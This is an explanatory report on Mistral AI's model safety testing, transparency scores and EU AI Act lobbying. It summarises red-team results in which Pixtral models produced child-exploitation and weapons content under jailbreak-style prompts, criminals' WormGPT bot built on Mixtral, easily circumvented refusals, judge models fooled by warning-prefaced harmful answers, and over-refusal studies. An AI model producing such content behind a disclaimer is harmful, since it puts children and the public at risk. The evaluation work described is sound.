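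404 Media acknowledged that much of this information was already online, but noted that Google's first result for the question about killing a spouse was a domestic violence hotline. The article gave no overall refusal rate and did not ask rival models the same questions, so it showed that Mistral 7B would answer such questions, but not how often or how unusual that was.

A month earlier, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had also addressed the problem of models refusing too much in *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Röttger's main complaint about Mistral was that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to release them. He thought a well-funded company offering an alternative to Llama 2, whose developers had made safety a central aim, should at least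 have told people that the model was unmoderated.

An archived copy of Mistral's website shows that the company added a short statement to the release page some time after Röttger's post. In it, Mistral called the instruct model a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism" and invited the community to help make it respect guardrails. Mistral added a similar line on Hugging Face but did not change the model.

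On 4 October Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, defended the release at a conference in London. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a language model to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware, and argued that the maker of each application should be responsible for its safety. He thought the best approach was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what to answer. He accepted that Mistral should give developers the tools to do this.

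Mensch's argument is a reasonable defence of releasing a model without built-in refusals. But it doesn't address Röttger's complaint, because application makers who are responsible for safety need to know how the model behaves without protection. They could learn from the new statement that moderation was missing, but not how the model behaved without it.

### SimpleSafetyTests

In *SimpleSafetyTests* (November 2023), Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 plainly harmful requests in English, 20 in each of five areas: child abuse, suicide and self-harm, physical harm, fraud, and illegal items. They gave the requests to 15 models, 11 open and 4 closed, first with no system prompt and then with the four-sentence safety prompt that Mistral had written for its own model.

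Three trained annotators labelled each of the 3,000 responses as safe or unsafe, with the majority deciding. All three agreed in 92 per cent of cases. Safe responses could include explanations of the danger or offers of help as well as flat refusals, so the share of safe responses is a slightly broader measure than the refusal rate.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe, no system prompt | Unsafe, with Mistral's safety prompt |
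|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | closed | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | open | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 1% | 0% |
| Falcon 40B | open | 1% | 0% |
| Zephyr-β 7B | open | 36% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | open | 49% | 10% |
| Wizard-Mega 13B | open | 50% | 15% |
| Dolly v2 12B | open | 69% | 73% |

(The paper gives Mistral's figure without the prompt as 49 per cent in its table and 46 per cent in one sentence. With only 100 requests, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the difference hardly matters.)

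Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to about half of the requests. The rate ranged from 35 per cent for requests about child abuse to 65 per cent for those about fraud. The safety prompt prevented most of these answers, which supports Mistral's claim that the prompt works.

Mistral's own test, in which the prompted model declined all 175 requests, looks too favourable by comparison. If the model's failure rate on Mistral's questions had been 10 per cent, the chance of it refusing all 175 would have been about one in 100 million. Mistral must have used easier questions or scored the answers more leniently.

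Across both settings, 27 per cent of the open models' responses were unsafe, against 2 per cent for the closed models. But Llama 2 and Falcon, which were also open, almost never failed. Developers' training choices mattered more than whether they published the weights.

Two versions of Zephyr, both made by training Mistral 7B further, differed widely in safety. Mistral had invited the community to do roughly this kind of training. Without a system prompt, Zephyr-α gave unsafe answers to 9 per cent of requests, while its successor, Zephyr-β, did so for 36 per cent.

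Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleSafetyTests has limits. A model that passes may still fail on subtler requests, and because the suite contains no harmless questions, it can't show whether a model scored well by refusing too much. Failing is more informative, because almost any application should refuse these blunt requests, and a model that answers them will probably answer disguised ones as well.

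### Enkrypt AI's tests of the Pixtral models

The most alarming figures about Mistral come from Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells security and compliance products for AI. In May 2025 it tested Pixtral 12B and the larger Pixtral Large, which both accept images and text, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paired them with images. It designed the prompts to imitate how people try to get past safety measures, so the test was much harder than SimpleSafetyTests. The models replied only in text, and people reviewed the replies.

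Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) reports that, on average across the two Mistral models, 68 per cent of prompts produced harmful content, rising to 90 per cent for weapons prompts. It describes Pixtral Large as 60 times more likely than either rival to produce material on child exploitation. For weapons, the report gives a figure of 40 times in its summary and 18 times in its detailed results.

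The multiples sound more precise than they are. No model can fail more than 100 per cent of the time, so a rival that failed 60 times less often failed on at most 1.7 per cent of the prompts, or about eight of 500. A few more failures would have cut the multiple sharply. The weapons figures have the same problem. Pixtral failed on 90 per cent of those prompts, so a multiple of 18 implies that the rivals failed on 5 per cent, and a multiple of 40 implies a little over 2 per cent. Pixtral's own failure rates are better evidence because they don't depend on a handful of answers from other models.

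The report contains other careless errors. It lists the Claude model as 3 Sonnet on one page and 3.7 Sonnet on another, and describes the weapons test in one passage as covering cybersecurity instead of radiological and nuclear questions. Enkrypt responsibly removed nearly all the harmful text from the two examples it printed, so readers can't judge whether the answers contained anything accurate enough to use. In the example about child exploitation, both models mixed the requested material with warnings that it was illegal or for prevention only. The printed parts of the nerve-agent answers contain no such warning.

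Enkrypt had a commercial reason to find problems, since it sells the kind of guardrails and continuous monitoring it recommends. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't make the 68 per cent failure rate wrong. Some independent work is consistent with Enkrypt's result. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two generations of GPT, Claude, Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. Claude refused most often in both generations, and Pixtral Large refused less often than Pixtral 12B. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused much less often than their predecessors. The study counted refusals as the least harmful kind of answer, so part of Claude's good score for harmlessness came from declining to answer.

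In response, a Mistral spokesperson said that the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" (Davies, 2025, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*). The spokesperson called red-teaming for child abuse material essential, said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic", and promised to examine the results in detail. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Davies that it was not then working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral had signed up to Thorn's child-safety principles the year before, so the two did have a partnership, but it apparently did not include this kind of testing.

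Enkrypt tested Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform and Pixtral Large through Amazon's, so both companies could have put filters between the user and the model. A developer's inability to control copies on other people's machines therefore doesn't explain the results. Mistral had been selling a moderation service for six months by then, but customers had to opt in.

### Governments compare models

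AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B) (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore's institute led the exercise. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's rules. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, though some languages got only part of the set. Another AI model scored every answer, and human annotators then reviewed the scores and made the final judgement.

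Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports tests of two models, one of them from Mistral. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. The institutes withheld which was which, so the result can't be used for or against Mistral. It is also unclear which Mistral model they tested. The report names Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, but puts both models at 20 to 30 billion, so either the name or the size is wrong. The report warns against using the tests to judge whether a model is safe to release.

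The exercise's AI judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 8.3 per cent in French. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed. The Pixtral models' answers in Enkrypt's child-exploitation example also combined a warning with harmful content. Automated scoring alone could therefore make such models look safer than they are.

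On 29 December 2025, South Korea's science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Mistral 0.3 (the third version of Mistral 7B) and Meta's Llama 3.1, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The ministry ran the evaluation with the country's AI safety institute and TTA, a telecommunications standards body, according to Edaily, a Korean business newspaper. Neither outlet reported scores, so the size of Kanana's lead is unclear.

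The choice of rivals also favoured Kakao. Mistral 0.3 dates from May 2024, and Mistral had released several newer small models by the time of the announcement. The result shows that a new Korean model refused better, or was safer in some other way, than a Mistral model about a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence about the models Mistral offered at the end of 2025.

Even so, governments have very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the results, the ministry told Money Today (2026). It counted two joint projects by Britain and the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, Australia or France, Mistral's home country. It presumably left out the multilingual exercise, which kept the scores anonymous.

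### The newer models

Tests of Mistral's 2026 models suggest that they refuse harmful requests much more often than Mistral 7B did in 2023, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Hannibal Mistral*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test by one author, who used 30 requests from a standard set of 313 harmful ones and had an AI model score the answers. Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 refused 28 or 29 of the 30 requests (93 to 97 per cent), which the author considered about the same as similar open models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba. Ministral 8B, a smaller Mistral model from December 2025, refused 77 per cent. Microsoft had separately tested Ministral 8B on the full set and found that it gave harmful answers 30.5 per cent of the time. The two results are close enough to suggest that the small sample was not badly off.

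Those figures cover plainly worded requests. The author thought the newer models' refusals were shallow because they were far easier to get around than those of rival models. If that is right, Mistral has largely fixed the kind of failure Röttger found, but the kind Enkrypt tested for remains.

A larger test gave a less flattering result even without that complication. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026) ran 2,693 prompts through Mistral Small 4 and used two AI judges to score the answers. The model refused between 73.7 and 88.4 per cent. Its refusal rate in English was the lowest of the four models in the study, which included one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two tests don't really contradict each other, because they used different requests and judges, and a score of 28 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79 to 98 per cent.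 The larger study deserves more weight, and it puts Mistral Small 4 well ahead of the 2023 model but still behind its rivals.

In *TriEval* (2026), a small test of four models, Mistral 7B declined every hostile prompt, as did Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a model from Anthropic. *TriEval* concluded that instruction training normally teaches models to refuse explicit harmful requests. That does not hold in general, because annotators for SimpleSafetyTests found that an instruction-trained Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers about half the time. Easier prompts or a later version of the model in *TriEval* might explain the difference. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of automated safety tests, found that an earlier Ministral 8B tended to refuse harmless questions more than most of the models it compared.

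### From a harmful answer to actual harm

All of these tests measure what a model will write. For harm to follow, a person has to want to cause it, the answer has to be correct and useful, and the person has to act on it. The answer also has to help them more than a search engine or another model would, which is known as marginal risk. Neither Röttger's list nor Enkrypt's report claims that anyone was harmed. Someone in a crisis who asks about suicide is a different case, because a bad answer could do damage without adding any new information.

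There is some evidence that criminals have used a Mistral model. In June 2025, researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, reported on a chatbot that a seller had advertised on a criminal forum as WormGPT, a label for chatbots that help with fraud and hacking. They obtained the bot's standing instructions, which included the name Mixtral and technical settings that match Mixtral's design. They found that a second bot sold under the same name ran on Grok, xAI's closed model.

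The attribution is fairly strong, since a seller would have little reason to invent Mixtral's technical settings in instructions that customers were never meant to see. But it rests on text the seller wrote and on one company's analysis. The report shows that somebody built a criminal product on Mixtral. It doesn't identify anyone defrauded or hacked using the product, and a criminal could have written a phishing email with many other models, as the Grok version shows.

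If the seller ran the Grok bot through xAI's servers, xAI could close the account. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* bans weapons development, help with obtaining illegal drugs and any sexual material involving children, but Mistral can enforce it only against customers of its own services.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Text from Mixtral carries no mark that identifies the model, so a fraud investigator who reads a convincing email can't tell whether Mixtral, ChatGPT or a person wrote it. To find out, the police would usually need to seize a computer with the model on it or find someone willing to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own logs, and they publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. Closed models will therefore appear in public records of misuse more often than open ones, even if criminals use the two equally.

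## What has Mistral disclosed about its models?

Mistral has described the design of several models in detail and its training methods in part, but it has published almost nothing about training data. Outsiders could measure how often Mistral 7B refused harmful requests, but they have to rely on what Mistral publishes to learn what went into a model's training, how much computing it took or which tests the company ran before release.

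### Six models compared

A dash in the table means that no public statement by Mistral on the point is known.

| Model | Training data | Computing power | Training method | Safety tests | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Public instruction datasets for the instruct version, not named; nothing on the base model | — | Plain fine-tuning of the instruct version | 175 unsafe requests, with the safety prompt on; a test of the model as a filter | — |
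| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | Text from the open web; an unnamed feedback dataset | — | Example instructions, then DPO | Two bias tests | — |
| Large 2 (2024) | A large share of code and many languages; no sources | — | A sentence or two on reducing invented answers | — | Emissions, water and materials, but no electricity figure |
| Large 3 (2025) | — | 3,000 chips; no duration | "From scratch"; no stages | — | — |
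| Medium 3.5 (2026) | — | — | — | — | — |
| Large 4 (2026) | — | — | — | Cyber refusals | — |

The last two rows are the least certain. Mistral can publish a paper weeks after releasing the model, and Large 4 was only days old in early October 2026, so more documents may follow.

Mistral deliberately withholds information about its training data. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes Mistral's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The policy covers both open and closed models, and Mistral also keeps its training code private.

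Mistral discloses a little more in its terms of service. It may train on conversations in the free, Pro and Student versions of Le Chat unless the user opts out, on feedback that users send, and on material that its automated moderation flags. It does not disclose how much of its training data comes from these conversations.

Mistral documents a program called MistralAI-User, which fetches web pages when a Le Chat user's question calls for them, and says the program does not collect training data. When Stanford CRFM checked in 2025, it found no named Mistral crawler that does. A newspaper that blocked MistralAI-User would have kept its articles out of some Le Chat answers, but would have had no assurance that they wouldn't be used to train the next model.

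Mistral AI has given a concrete figure for computing power only for Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 H200s, a type of NVIDIA chip. It did not say how long the training took. An H200 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and large training runs might achieve a third of that. On those assumptions, 3,000 chips would take nearly four months to reach 10^25 operations, the amount above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A two-month run would have stayed well below that threshold and a six-month run would have crossed it, so the chip count alone is not enough to tell whether Large 3 did.

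Mistral has been more open about method, though mostly for its smaller models. In a 2025 paper on Magistral, its first reasoning model, the company explained in some detail how it used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. When Mistral launched Large 3, it linked to a research paper on the three Ministral models released at the same time, which have 3 to 14 billion weights, but it offered no such paper for Large 3.

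### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score this kind of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's most important model, with one point for each yes. The questions range from the size of the training data to whether the company protects whistleblowers.

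Companies could submit their own reports, and seven did. Mistral did not, so the researchers assembled its report from public documents. They also used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed, and it found more material on 12 of the questions about use and policy. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then sent each company its draft scores and invited corrections.

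Mistral scored 18 out of 100 for Mistral Medium 3. That put it 11th of 13, ahead of only Midjourney and xAI, which scored 14 each. IBM came first with 95.

| Part of the index | Points available | Mistral | Average of the 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 0 | 9.2 |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Use, policies and monitoring | 36 | 12 | 17.8 |

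Mistral and Midjourney were the only companies to score zero on inputs. Mistral earned no points on disclosure of its data sources, dataset size, chips, energy use or costs.

Mistral also scored zero on all five questions about risk. It had not listed the risks it considered while developing Medium 3, published any risk results, given outsiders the means to repeat such tests, or named anyone who had tested the model before release or under contract. It also scored zero on a separate question about risk thresholds, the core of a safety framework. This lack of disclosure was fairly common. Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI also scored zero on the five risk questions, and only four of the 13 companies published risk results when they released their models. Mistral did publish results on 14 capability benchmarks when it announced Medium 3.

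Some of the 18 points are generous. Three came from a single clause in Mistral's terms that forbids customers to test its products for vulnerabilities. Wan and colleagues' index measures openness, so it gives points to a company that makes clear it has no reward scheme for people who find flaws, no process for reporting flaws, and no legal protection for researchers. These points therefore reflect missing safety practices rather than good ones.

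Another point, for methods of detecting AI-written text, is based on a clause about watermarking the models Mistral supplies to certain customers. The clause seems to be about tracing leaked copies of a model, which would not help a teacher identify an AI-written essay.

Other marks are harsh. Mistral named six services that offered or would soon offer Medium 3 but got no credit because it had not ranked them. It stated that the model accepts text and images and produces text, but lost the point for basic properties because it withheld the model's size and design. It had also publicly committed to testing its models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, but got no credit because it described no specific safeguards. The total of 18 understates how much Mistral has written about its products, but not how much it has written about data or risk, where there was almost nothing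 to credit.

### Did Mistral become less open?

Mistral's score fell by 37 points from 55 in the previous edition, in May 2024, the biggest fall of any company. Stanford University (2025) described Mistral as having "decreased their transparency significantly". That is probably true to some extent, but the two scores measure different things.

The 2025 edition of the test has 100 questions, of which 55 are new, 36 are reworked from old ones, and 9 are unchanged. Many of the questions became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

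The index had also scored a different model in 2024, the open-weight Mistral 7B. Medium 3 was closed, so Mistral lost the point for open weights and could no longer rely on published files to answer questions about the model's design. Mistral had also written its own report for the 2024 edition, and companies could use those reports to disclose information they had never published before.

But the new questions can't explain all of Mistral's drop. Amazon lost 2 points, Google lost 6, and Anthropic, which had also stopped submitting its own report, lost 5. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both rose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the five companies scored on open-weight models did better on average than the eight scored on closed ones. Mistral's score therefore probably fell partly because it moved its best model behind its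 own servers and partly because it decided not to participate. The published scores aren't enough to separate these causes.

Large 3, a later open model, would have scored only slightly better. Its model card lists its size, components and design, and the number and type of chips. Those disclosures and the open weights might have earned four or five more points under the 2025 rules. With no other changes, Mistral would have scored about 22 or 23, still below Alibaba's 26, and would still have scored zero on data and risk.

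### Large 3 in other people's records

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) is an entry in a database that records which parts of a model its developer has made public. The Dutch Research Council supports the database. The entry lists the weights of both the base and instruct models as published, and the licence as Apache 2.0. It lists no information on the data for either version, no training code, no paper and no datasheet (a document describing how a dataset was put together).

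The entry reports no information on hardware, although Mistral's card opens with the 3,000 chips. The entry's link to the model card leads to a page for a different model by the Chinese company MiniMax. But the entry accurately describes the card as mainly about running the model, since much of Large 3's card consists of commands and sample code.

NVIDIA's catalogue card for Mistral AI's Large 3 marks eight entries "Undisclosed". Four cover the training data (its kind, how Mistral collected it, how Mistral labelled it, and its properties), three cover similar details of the test data, and one is the maximum length of the model's answers. NVIDIA states that it did not develop the model and has to rely on the developer for such facts, so Mistral had presumably not supplied this information by launch day, though the card doesn't show that it refused to.

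NVIDIA's card is more useful than Mistral's own in that it prints the benchmark results as numbers, while Mistral presented them as images. On five tests of the base model, Large 3 came first on two, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, came first on the other three. Mistral seems willing to publish capability results even when a rival beats it.

### The environmental study

In July 2025 Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of Large 2. This type of study counts a product's environmental effects from manufacture to use, which companies normally keep private. Mistral worked with Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, and ADEME, France's environment agency, and two other firms reviewed the study.

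The study put Large 2's footprint at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit of metal and mineral depletion. A 400-token answer in Le Chat, roughly a page of text, produced 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water and 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent. At that rate, Large 2's total emissions equal those of about 18 billion answers.

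These figures are valuable because few companies publish any. In the 2025 index, ten of the 13 companies published none of the key information about the environmental effects of building their main model. Among the big American technology groups, only Meta gave a figure, 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4. Mistral's total is ten times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because Mistral's study also counted the model's use and the manufacture of equipment.

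The study's main totals combine training with use, so they don't show the environmental impact of training alone, and they don't include electricity consumption. Mistral said the totals covered 18 months of use up to January 2025, but it released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the period may include development. Stanford CRFM listed the study in its report on Medium 3 but awarded no points for it, because CRFM's questions were about the energy, carbon and water involved in training Medium 3. Mistral has published no comparable study for Large 3.

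### The training-data summary

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different tasks), including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the websites from which they collected the most text.

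Large 3 came out in December 2025, so Mistral had to publish a summary of its training data at release. It is unclear whether it has done so. The model card doesn't contain or link to a summary. Mistral's announcement refers customers to an "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation, which is the most likely place for one. The European Open Source AI Index, in an entry generated in April 2026, still listed no information on the training data. Its compilers have made other mistakes, so they may well have missed a document on the hub. But a summary that specialists couldn't find would be of little use to a novelist trying to learn whether Mistral had copied her books.

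Medium 3, the model in the Stanford index, came out in May 2025 and falls under the later deadline. Its score of zero on data therefore doesn't mean Mistral broke the law.

### Why keep quiet?

Mistral says it withholds details of its datasets and training methods because they are proprietary. This argument is stronger for Mistral than for most companies. Rivals can download the weights of Large 3 for free, so much of what Mistral has left to protect is its knowledge of how to make the next model, which it also sells by training custom models for clients. A detailed list of data sources would help competitors with far more money copy what worked.

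Copyright may be another reason, though Mistral has not given it as one. Wan and colleagues note that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. Mistral reportedly took the opposite approach in 2023, when it planned to open its datasets. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities because documenting a danger may make it harder to defend themselves if someone is harmed.

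Wan and colleagues respond that every developer faces these reasons, yet some still disclose a great deal. IBM answered all 34 questions about inputs and put the cost of its Granite model at about $10 million. The company Writer also published its costs and computing power. They conclude that withholding information is largely a choice. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored best, but Mistral ranked near the bottom even though most of its income comes from businesses and governments.

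The comparison with IBM is limited because Granite is a small, cheap model and IBM has less to lose by revealing how it built it. The companies thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it, which makes sense if secrecy is more valuable at the frontier. But the index covers more than recipes. A company can list just its five largest data sources, round figures to one digit, and get credit for explaining that a contract forbids it to reveal what it paid for data.

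The trade-secret argument is weakest for safety tests. A competitor could learn very little about how to build Large 3 from the share of harmful requests it declines, but that figure could be very useful to a hospital deciding whether to add a filter. The hospital can at least run the test itself on an open-weight model, whereas before testing Medium 3 it would have had to check whether Mistral's ban on vulnerability testing covered the test.

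## What did Mistral ask for in the EU AI Act, and what did it get?

In 2023, no European law required Mistral to publish its training data or safety tests. The EU AI Act has since partly changed that. Mistral spent much of 2023 trying to keep such duties out of the Act, arguing that the law should regulate how people use AI and not the models themselves. The final Act does regulate models, but the duties it imposes are much lighter than those the European Parliament had proposed.

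### From regulating uses to regulating models

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required some others to be transparent. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

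General models did not fit this scheme, because European product-safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, and a large language model has many uses its developer never thought of. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, compared such models to "mouldable digital plasticine" and argued that they fell outside the Act. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk rules, while the developer of the model inside it would have had no duties.

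The Parliament voted in June 2023 to close this gap. Its text covered "foundation models", large models trained on broad data that others adapt to their own purposes. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, developers would have had to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and lower their environmental impact. They would also have had to register and document each model before putting it on the market, and pass standard tests, according to Bjarnason's *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*. These duties would have applied to open-source models too, so Mistral would have had to meet them before releasing a model by magnet link.

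### Engines, hammers and the C language

In November 2023 Mensch extended his earlier comparison of models with programming languages, in a statement that Willison quoted on his blog. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," Mensch wrote, arguing that governments instead ban the malware and strengthen their networks. He called a foundation model an engine, and thought it made no sense to regulate an engine without a use. He saw a language model as a more convenient way of programming a computer than C, and thought nothing in its behaviour justified a different kind of law.

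This argument is persuasive for many uses of AI. The same model can draft a restaurant's menu and reject a job applicant, but only the rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood. A rule that applies to the model itself doesn't distinguish between these uses.

The comparison with C is weaker where the model itself supplies the dangerous knowledge. Someone who wants to write a virus in C has to know how viruses work, but a capable model may supply both the method and the code. Developers can partly control how readily a model does this through training, and the makers of C had no similar control.

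There is also an economic objection. Lawyers and economists sometimes assign a duty to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. *What's Missing from the EU AI Act*, an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, applied this idea to foundation models and concluded that fixing an error once in the model is better than fixing it a thousand times in separate applications. If 1,000 companies build on a model that writes fraudulent emails on request, one round of training by the developer could save each company from building its own filter.

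In a podcast interview, according to machine-made notes on the website TubeGraph, Mensch argued that regulators should put pressure on the makers of applications. Those companies would then demand better models, which would put "second order pressure" on developers such as Mistral. This should work when the fault hurts the buyer, such as when a bank's model quotes customers the wrong interest rate. But a bank has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger write malware.

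### The lobbying of 2023

Many of the details of Mistral's lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence and wanted stricter rules. Bram Vranken, who wrote the Social Europe article, works there, so the two accounts are not independent. Both accounts are more reliable about who met whom than about what the meetings achieved.

Cédric O was the central figure. He advised President Emmanuel Macron and his prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, and was France's junior minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the minutes of a parliamentary hearing, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

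At the end of June 2023, about two weeks after the Parliament's vote, 150 European companies published an open letter arguing that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". O initiated the letter with the chairman of Airbus and a partner in a venture fund. Soon afterwards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act, to discuss generative AI. Mistral was just over two months old and had not yet released a model. It also opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer, with O in charge of EU relations.

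Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had been able to say something one week and see the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the dinner did much to shape France's position on the Act. That is possible, but in the words it quotes, Polu doesn't say which announcement he meant.

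The campaigners also accuse O of a conflict of interest, and some French senators have criticised him. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority for public officials had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also says his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, presumably on paper, since Mistral was not listed. It does not report any ruling that he broke these restrictions.

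The group contrasts O's work for Mistral with a speech he gave in New York in 2022, when he was still a minister. "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," he said, even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. Under oath at the French hearing in May 2026, O said his positions had not changed at all. He pointed out that ChatGPT did not exist before November 2022, and said the provisions he opposed had entered the text in September 2023.

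The first part of this defence is reasonable, since O still supports strict rules for risky uses of AI, including those that apply to his current company, which sells educational products to parents. The date he gave is harder to accept, because the Parliament had adopted duties for all foundation models in June and the letter he helped start followed almost immediately, though the idea of stricter rules for the most powerful models did gain ground that autumn.

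Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, was making the same case in Berlin. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In October, officials from France, Germany and Italy met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI.

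The dispute came to a head on 9 November (some accounts say the 10th) in closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. Spain, then chairing the Council, had proposed tiered rules that put heavier duties on more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy now opposed any such rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the privacy association IAPP that the chance of a deal had looked like "maybe 0% or 10%" that day.

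Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under the three governments' plan, OpenAI would have had to follow the law for ChatGPT, the application, if its use was high-risk, but would have regulated itself for GPT-4, the underlying model. Voss replied that the Parliament could not accept this and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued with O on X and objected to former officeholders doing political work on their old portfolios.

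Both sides claimed to be protecting small companies. Mistral and its allies wanted to protect European start-ups that train models and would have to pay for compliance. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, was concerned about the many smaller businesses that build applications, which it argued would carry the legal burden if a handful of large developers supervised themselves. Not all supporters of openness sided with Mistral. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called a failure to impose binding rules on foundation models "a gross mistake". Meyer also reported that Europe's creative industries wanted the rules, largely to learn where developers had got their training data.

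Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". France and Germany themselves argued that the rules would hurt companies like Mistral, according to IAPP, which is good evidence that the two companies mattered. But Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had also lobbied at the highest level, and both governments had their own reasons to want a national AI company, so nobody can say whether they would have taken the same position without Mistral.

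### The December deal

The Commission had tried to break the deadlock in November with a text that dropped the term "foundation models" and put duties on the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models". Negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. Mistral had posted the magnet link to Mixtral 8x7B on 8 December.

The final Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. All developers must write technical documentation that the authorities can request, give information to companies building on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, but the copyright policy and data summary are still required.

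The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Developers must test these models (including by red-teaming), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to them, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out.

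At the chip speeds assumed earlier for Large 3, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 8.3 million chip-hours, which would cost around €17 million at an assumed rental price of €2 per chip-hour.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Mistral's position | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | All foundation models | None | All general-purpose models |
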